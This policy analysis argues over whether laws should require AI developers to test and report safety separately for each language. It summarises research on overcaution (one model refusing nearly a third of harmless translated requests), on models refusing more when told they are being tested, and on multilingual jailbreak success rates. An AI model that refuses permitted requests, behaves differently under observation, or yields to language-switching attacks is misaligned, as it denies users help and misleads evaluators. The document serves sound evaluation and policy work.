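Reporting under an older voluntary scheme, the G7 countries' Hiroshima Process, can also be vague. The scheme has a code of conduct for AI developers and a reporting framework run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. OpenAI's submission, *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, states that the more than 100 outside testers of GPT-4o spoke 45 languages between them, but the passage doesn't state how many of those languages they used to attack the model.

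### New York, South Korea and India

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, after agreeing with legislators to bring it close to California's SB 53. It is due to take effect in January 2027. The Act gives companies less time to report safety incidents than SB 53 does, but it also focuses on catastrophic risk. It is unlikely to make companies disclose which languages they test.

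South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires developers of models trained with at least 10^26 operations to assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life and report the results to the science ministry. It doesn't specify that the assessment should cover Korean. The ministry could presumably ask a foreign company whether its assessment did, but the government promised at least a year without fines while companies adjust.

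India published voluntary AI governance guidelines in November 2025. They recommend assessing risks based on evidence of harm in India, which would naturally include harm in Indian languages. They don't require companies to test in any of the 22 languages listed in India's constitution.

China's rules come closest to requiring safety tests in a particular language. Public chatbots there must pass a test before launch, and in practice that test is mainly in Chinese.

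### A precedent from social media

The EU already requires some technology companies to report on their safety work by language. Under Article 42 of the Digital Services Act, very large online platforms (those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU) must publish a report on their content moderation every six months. The report must include the number of moderators for each applicable official EU language and describe the moderators' qualifications and linguistic expertise.

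They must also publish indicators of accuracy for their automated moderation, "broken down by each official language of the Member States". The closest equivalent for an AI model would be the error rate of its safeguard classifiers in each language.

The first reports, in late 2023, showed large differences between languages. X, formerly Twitter, listed 2,294 moderators for English, 81 for German, and one each for Dutch and Polish. It listed none for 13 of the EU's 24 official languages, including Greek and Swedish.

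X's next report showed that it had cut its moderation team by almost 20% since the first report and reduced its coverage from 11 EU languages to seven. The European Commission pointed out both cuts in May 2024, when it formally asked X for more information about its moderation. A single staff total would have shown the smaller team, but not that four languages had lost their moderators.

Moderator headcounts are a limited measure of safety because software does much of the moderation and one person may cover several languages. A platform with five good Latvian moderators could also protect Latvian speakers better than one with 20 who are poorly trained.

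The accuracy figures should be more informative, but companies initially had a lot of freedom in how they calculated them. One possible measure is the share of automated removals that the company later reversed. A low share in Maltese could mean that the software works well, or that few Maltese speakers appeal. The share also doesn't measure how much harmful Maltese content the software missed.

The Commission responded to the inconsistent reports by adopting standard templates in November 2024. Platforms had to start collecting data in the new format in July 2025, and the first reports using it were due in early 2026, more than two years after the original reports.

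## Should rules require developers to test in more languages?

Requiring developers to publish safety results separately for each language is fairly easy to defend, because the results would be useful whether the gaps between languages are large or small. Requiring them to test a long list of languages is harder to defend, because the value of that rule depends on how well safety carries over to untested languages, how much attackers gain by switching languages, and how companies would respond to the cost. The evidence on all three is mixed or thin.

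### The case for a duty

Supporters of requiring tests in more languages mainly argue that users deserve similar protection whatever language they write in, that a person seeking harmful help can choose the language in which a model's safeguards are weakest, and that developers have little commercial reason to test in languages with few customers.

*Translating Safety* (Peppin, Fadaee and colleagues, 2024), from the research lab of the AI company Cohere, argues that developers and policymakers must make models safe in every language and culture in which companies deploy them. *Towards Safe Multilingual Frontier AI* (Kanepajs, Ivanov and Moulange, 2024) points out that the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights prohibits discrimination based on language, and argues that models that are less safe in some languages could lead to violations of the Charter.

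But similar protection doesn't require similar testing. By Kanepajs and colleagues' own figures, only about 2.2 million of the roughly 420 million speakers of the EU's 24 official languages have a low-resource one as their mother tongue. A company with a fixed safety budget could protect far more people by spending it on German than on Maltese.

Companies sell their models to Maltese speakers. Schlaepfer (2026), in *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Should Tackle the AI Language Gap*, points out that people who write in low-resource languages often pay more for the same content, because models split it into more tokens and companies usually charge by the token. Someone who pays more can reasonably expect the company to have checked the product in their language. That justifies some testing in Maltese, though not as much as in German.

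*A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (Gaikwad, 2026) compares untested languages with groups that medical researchers used to leave out. From 1977 to 1993, the US Food and Drug Administration kept women who could become pregnant out of most early drug trials, so the data on doses and side effects came mostly from men. The agency has since expected trials to include women, and Gaikwad wants a similar requirement for AI safety benchmarks. The comparison is a good argument for testing groups that may get different results, but it doesn't help much in deciding how many languages to include, because drug regulators don't have to choose among thousands of groups.

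The claim about attackers is the most important one for people who don't speak small languages, because a weapon built with instructions in Yoruba could hurt anyone. Kanepajs and colleagues tested five models from 2024 in the EU's 24 official languages. GPT-4o and Mistral Large 2 complied with harmful requests more often in languages with less text online. The other three, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.1 405B, showed no significant pattern.

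Since then, developers have made the simplest version of this attack much less effective. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru, 2026) cites a study in which a 2023-era model gave unsafe answers to about 83% of jailbreak attempts in Swahili. In a 2026 repeat, newer commercial models mostly resisted single translated requests. Longer conversations still produced harmful answers 42% to 71% of the time, depending on the model and the African language. But Onuoha and colleagues add that these longer attacks worked about as well in English, so an attacker would gain little by switching languages. These results support testing longer conversations more than they support testing more languages.

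At least one smaller model, however, is less safe in languages other than English. Gaikwad sent 75 harmful requests in each of six languages to Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model from 2024. The model gave no unsafe answers in English, but it gave 35 to the 375 requests in Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. Software did all the translation and grading, so the exact rate is doubtful, but the difference is too large to be chance. The claim about attackers therefore holds for some models but is doubtful for the best ones.

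Schlaepfer, a former Swiss diplomat, argues that market forces haven't produced enough investment in low-resource languages and probably won't. One reason to doubt this is that developers already do some of this work voluntarily. DeepSeek tested R1 in 50 languages, and ChatGPT's fastest growth has been in Africa and Asia, which gives OpenAI a commercial reason to care about the languages spoken there.

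Still, developers have more incentive to test ability than safety. A good exam score in Swahili helps to sell a model to Swahili speakers, but the victims of a Swahili scam written with it may not be customers. Voluntary reporting has also been sparse for AI models that process speech, a neighbouring field. *RedVox* (2026) reviews the documents for 38 of these models. Only 11 report safety tests, overwhelmingly in English alone, and three more discuss safety without specifying the languages. Most of the 38 don't come from frontier developers, so this is only a rough guide to what companies like OpenAI would do.

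Developers could also wait for complaints after release and fix each problem as it appears. Gaikwad accepts that this works to some extent, but argues that it works worst in the languages developers test least. Databases of AI incidents draw mostly on English-language news, so the people who could fix a problem in Hausa are less likely to hear about it.

Even if all three claims are true, a duty to test is only worthwhile if developers act on the results. Writing for Tech Policy Press, Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues say testing is only part of the solution and that companies should also add training data in more languages. *The Multilingual AI Gap Is Not Closing It Is Being Rebranded*, also in Tech Policy Press, questions whether more data and more published scores will lead to inclusion. A duty to test could produce years of poor Hausa scores with no improvement, but without scores it would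 be hard to tell whether models had improved in Hausa at all.

### The case against

The most obvious objection is that there are more than 7,000 languages. Kanepajs and colleagues want developers to report how vulnerable their models are to jailbreaks in all of them, which is impossible if taken literally. They admit that even this wouldn't cover every attack, because attackers can mix languages in millions of ways. Schlaepfer accepts that investing in thousands of languages is hardly practical and suggests grouping languages and setting priorities across borders.

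For many languages, the materials for a good test don't exist yet. *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) sorts African languages by whether researchers could include them in a safety benchmark now. The criteria are the amount of text, the performance of current models, the number of speakers, and whether a country where people speak the language has a national AI policy. Fifteen languages are fully ready, including Hausa, Swahili, Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin. Ten are mostly ready, 33 are emerging, and the rest of Africa's more than 2,000 languages need basic work first.

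This shows that a rule could start with a manageable list of languages, but choosing them by their readiness for testing is risky. Languages with little text are less ready, and safety training also tends to carry over worst to them. Choosing by readiness could therefore leave out the languages with the largest gaps for years.

Another objection is that the gaps may close without a rule as models improve. The best models already help with harmful requests in African languages about as rarely as in English, or only slightly more often. However, companies also sell smaller, cheaper models, and Claude Haiku 4.5 did far worse in Yoruba than in English. A rule could account for progress by letting developers test a language less thoroughly once several releases have shown no gap.

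If a rule fixes the list of languages, developers may concentrate on those and neglect the rest. They may also train their models on the test questions, perhaps by accident. The Frontier Model Forum warns that most multilingual benchmarks are translations of older English ones. If a model has seen the English questions in training, its scores on the translations may be too high, and this is hard to detect. The Forum recommends keeping some test sets private and replacing them regularly. A regulator could also pick a few extra languages at random shortly before each release, so that developers couldn't know in advance which ones to prepare for.

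A model may also behave better because it detects that it is being tested. Garg, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English*, sent the same requests to four open-weight models in English and five Indian languages, with and without a note that the conversation was a safety test. The note raised the refusal rate for harmful requests by 14.4 percentage points in the Indian languages and 10.6 points in English. This brought the Indian languages level with English, so a regulator who saw only the results with the note would have missed the gap that existed without it.

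Real safety tests usually make it less obvious that the model is being tested, and the experiment didn't include any of the largest models. But its result is a reason to write test prompts that look like ordinary messages and to check the scores against real conversations where privacy rules allow.

The most serious objection for speakers of small languages is that companies might respond to such rules by dropping support for those languages or refusing too many requests in them. As of 2024, Kanepajs and colleagues knew of no documented case in which a developer had cut off a language entirely, though developers had restricted other features, such as image generation.

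Excessive refusal is a more realistic worry. In tests by Neuwinger and colleagues, OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS 20B gave harmful answers to only 0.4% of translated harmful requests, but refused 31.8% of requests meant to be harmless. The true over-refusal rate may be lower, since human reviewers agreed with only 65% of the "harmless" labels they checked. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes how a safeguard classifier can also learn to rate text as more dangerous simply because it is in a non-Latin script. A company under pressure to improve its Amharic score might tolerate this flaw if it reported only its rate of harmful answers.

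Requiring developers to report over-refusal rates alongside harmless response rates would fix this. A model can give few harmful answers without constantly refusing. On the same tests, Alibaba's Qwen3.5 27B also gave harmful answers to 0.4% of the translated requests, but refused only 3.5% of the harmless ones. Adding more languages to safety training can have other drawbacks, though. Peppin and colleagues report that training their Aya 101 model to refuse in many languages cut harmful answers by 78% to 89%, but made its answers worse in general.

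### How many prompts a test needs

The cost of a duty depends heavily on how small a difference the test has to detect. Suppose a model's true harmless response rate is 97% in English and 95% in Bengali. The number of prompts needed in each language is approximately:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. The 1.96 sets a 5% limit on the chance of reporting a difference that doesn't exist, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real one. With rates of 0.97 and 0.95, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.0766 / 0.0004, or about 1,500 prompts in English and 1,500 in Bengali. Testing 20 languages to this standard takes about 30,000 prompts per model.

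Larger gaps are much cheaper to find:

| Rates to tell apart | Prompts per language | Prompts for 20 languages |
|---|---|---|
| 95% and 97% | 1,500 | 30,000 |
| 90% and 95% | 430 | 8,600 |
| 85% and 95% | 140 | 2,800 |

These figures are for a single comparison. A developer that compared 19 languages with English would get about one false alarm on average if the model were equally safe in all 20. A stricter standard that accounted for these false alarms would require about 2,800 prompts per language, or 57,000 in total.

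Using the same prompts in every language can reduce the number of prompts needed, because a request that is hard to handle in English is often hard in Bengali too. If the same 2% of prompts drew harmful help in both languages, about 780 prompts would be enough to tell 95% from 97%. But translated copies of one request aren't independent evidence, as Garg and colleagues point out about their own data. Neuwinger and colleagues used software to turn 200 English requests into 216,486 prompts in 60 languages. Their set covers many languages cheaply, but its results are less precise than the number of prompts suggests.

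Running test prompts in more languages costs little. Kanepajs and colleagues sent 200 prompts in each of 24 languages to five models for $134.54 in API charges. At that price, 30,000 prompts would cost less than $200.

Labor is the main expense. Suppose native speakers need three minutes to correct each translated prompt and two minutes to check each answer. Correcting 1,500 prompts in each of 19 languages would take about 1,400 hours, and checking 30,000 answers would take another 1,000. At $40 an hour, the total is roughly $97,000. Adding an equally large set of acceptable requests would double it. In 2024, Kanepajs and colleagues put the cost of developing a frontier model at over $100 million, so even the doubled cost would add about 0.2%.

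Cost is therefore a weak objection for a frontier developer to raise, and time is a better one. Neuwinger and colleagues note that recruiting native speakers for such sensitive work is slow, and Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 within about ten weeks. A developer can reuse its prompts for each new model, but someone still has to check the new answers. Tests of weapons knowledge would cost far more, because they need experts who also speak the language.

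### Five ways to design a rule

| Design | What it would show | Main cost | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclose tested languages, with separate results | Where each developer has tested and how the model did | Low, since developers already have much of the data | Any language a developer chooses not to test |
| Test every language above a usage threshold | How safe the model is for most current users | Moderate, and higher as use spreads | Attackers who pick rare languages, and people who don't use the product yet |
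| Test in three tiers | Small gaps in major languages and large gaps in many others | Moderate to high, depending on the tiers | Moderate gaps in low-resource languages |
| Support only tested languages | Which languages the developer vouches for | Low for developers, potentially high for speakers of other languages | What the model does in unsupported languages |
| Have government institutes run shared tests | How different companies' models compare on the same prompts | Mostly public money, spent once per language | Models the institutes can't access, and harms they don't think of |

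Disclosure has the widest support. Kanepajs and colleagues propose a demanding version for the most capable models in the EU. Developers would have to report results on ability in the 24 official languages as well as on jailbreaks, but outside auditors would run the tests. There would be no pass mark at first, because there isn't yet an authoritative test to base one on. Kanepajs and colleagues expect the requirements to become stricter over time, just as EU rules on disclosing carbon emissions led to tighter limits. Peppin and colleagues also call for reporting on language coverage. The Frontier Model Forum recommends separate results by language too, but as good practice for weapons and hacking tests rather than a legal duty.

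A list of tested languages can hide big differences in quality. Onuoha and colleagues warn that "14 languages, 20,000 examples" could mean a few hundred machine-translated prompts in one of those languages, checked by a single person. The creators of one dataset they examined set a minimum translation score of 70, but released Hausa policy documents that scored 66.4 alongside Swahili ones that scored 93.3. Onuoha and colleagues want developers to state how many prompts they used in each language, where the prompts came from and who checked them.

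Disclosure could also discourage testing, since a company that tests fewer languages has fewer bad scores to publish. A rule could reduce this problem by making companies list their most-used untested languages next to the tested ones. Readers would then see that Portuguese, for example, was not tested, without having to notice that it was missing.

**A usage threshold** would require developers to test each language that enough people use with their models. Peppin and colleagues and the Tech Policy Press writers both support testing the languages people use, but neither group proposes a number. At a threshold of 1% of a product's users, a language would need about 12 million weekly users on ChatGPT to qualify. At 0.1%, it would need 1.2 million. Developers of open-weight models can't count most of their users, so they would need a different measure, such as the number of speakers.

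This design would mostly add languages like Spanish and Portuguese, where safety tends to carry over well. It would protect many people if safety turned out not to carry over in those languages, but it would probably find fewer problems per language than testing in Yoruba or Tajik.

The Frontier Model Forum proposes three tiers of language coverage for safety testing. The first tier would give full coverage to a set of priority languages, chosen by number of speakers, the presence of people likely to cause harm, variety of language families and scripts, and available resources. The second would give basic coverage to additional languages. The third would give low-resource languages a minimum safety floor and targeted research. The Forum wants jailbreak tests to cover more languages than other tests do, because an attacker can use a language that hardly any customers write in.

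The Forum doesn't define the safety floor or suggest how many languages each tier should have. For example, a developer could use 1,500 prompts in each of 10 languages, 430 in each of 30 more, and 50 in each of another 60. That comes to 30,900 prompts for 100 languages, about the same as testing 20 languages with 1,500 prompts each. The smallest tests would catch only severe failures, but those are the ones an attacker is most likely to find. Tiers are therefore the most efficient of the testing designs, provided that someone other than the developer helps decide which languages go in each tier.

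**Limiting support to tested languages** is close to what Meta did with its lists for Llama, and none of the proposals above would make it law. A list alone, like Llama's, would warn users but wouldn't stop the model from answering in other languages. If the developer had to block those languages, their speakers would lose access to the product, and attackers could try romanised or mixed writing to get around the block. Of the five designs, this one gives developers the strongest incentive to drop small languages.

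**Shared government tests** would avoid a lot of duplicated work. If five companies each translated 1,500 prompts into 19 languages, they would produce 142,500 translations, but a shared set would need only 28,500. The Frontier Model Forum considers government institutes natural partners because they can bring together experts who are native speakers and keep sensitive prompts secure. The Tech Policy Press article also calls for evaluators who are independent of the companies, and Gaikwad wants regular funding for testing outside the West. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes has shown that several governments can build a test together, though they ran theirs on open-weight models. Testing a closed model before release would require the company's cooperation or a legal right of access.

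Governments may also disagree about what counts as harm. Chinese rules, for example, include content that undermines state power in their definition of harm. A shared test shouldn't reward a model for refusing to criticise a government. The institutes could agree on a core set of harms, such as weapons, fraud and child abuse, and let each country report its local additions separately.

Governments could get some of the same results without a new law. Schlaepfer suggests that they make investment in multilingual models a condition of public contracts. He also suggests that archives and public broadcasters share their data only with developers who commit to improving safety in the local language. A small country would have more bargaining power if it negotiated jointly with others that speak the same or related languages.

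### Which designs depend on disputed facts

The case for requiring disclosure depends less than the case for other rules on how well safety carries over between languages. Separate results for Bengali, for example, would either reassure Bengali speakers that safety carries over well from English or reveal that it doesn't. The main uncertainty is whether developers would respond by testing in fewer languages, which regulators could check by counting those listed in each new system card.

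Independent results from shared government tests would also be useful whether the gaps are large or small. The tests depend more on practical matters, such as funding, access to models and the quality of graders in each language.

The choice between the usage threshold and the tiers depends on how well safety carries over between languages. The threshold is most valuable if widely used languages still have serious gaps, but the evidence so far suggests that those gaps are usually small. If the worst gaps are in low-resource languages and attackers can get competent answers there, the tiers are more useful. There is good evidence of such gaps in smaller models but much less in the best ones. A developer could test one model using the tiers and publish the results, which would help to show whether the extra languages were worth testing.

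A rule limiting support to tested languages would benefit users if companies tested more languages to keep their customers, but it would hurt the people it was meant to protect if companies dropped the untested languages instead. No country appears to have tried such a rule for chatbots, so there is little evidence of how companies would respond.

Adding a minimum score to any of these designs would raise another dispute, over whether scores in different languages measure the same thing. Automated graders are less accurate in some languages than in others, so a regulator that required a score of 95% could approve a model in Japanese because the grader was inaccurate and reject it in a language where the grader was accurate. Until graders are about equally accurate across languages, requiring developers to publish their results, with the grader's error rate in each language, is easier to justify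 than requiring a particular score.
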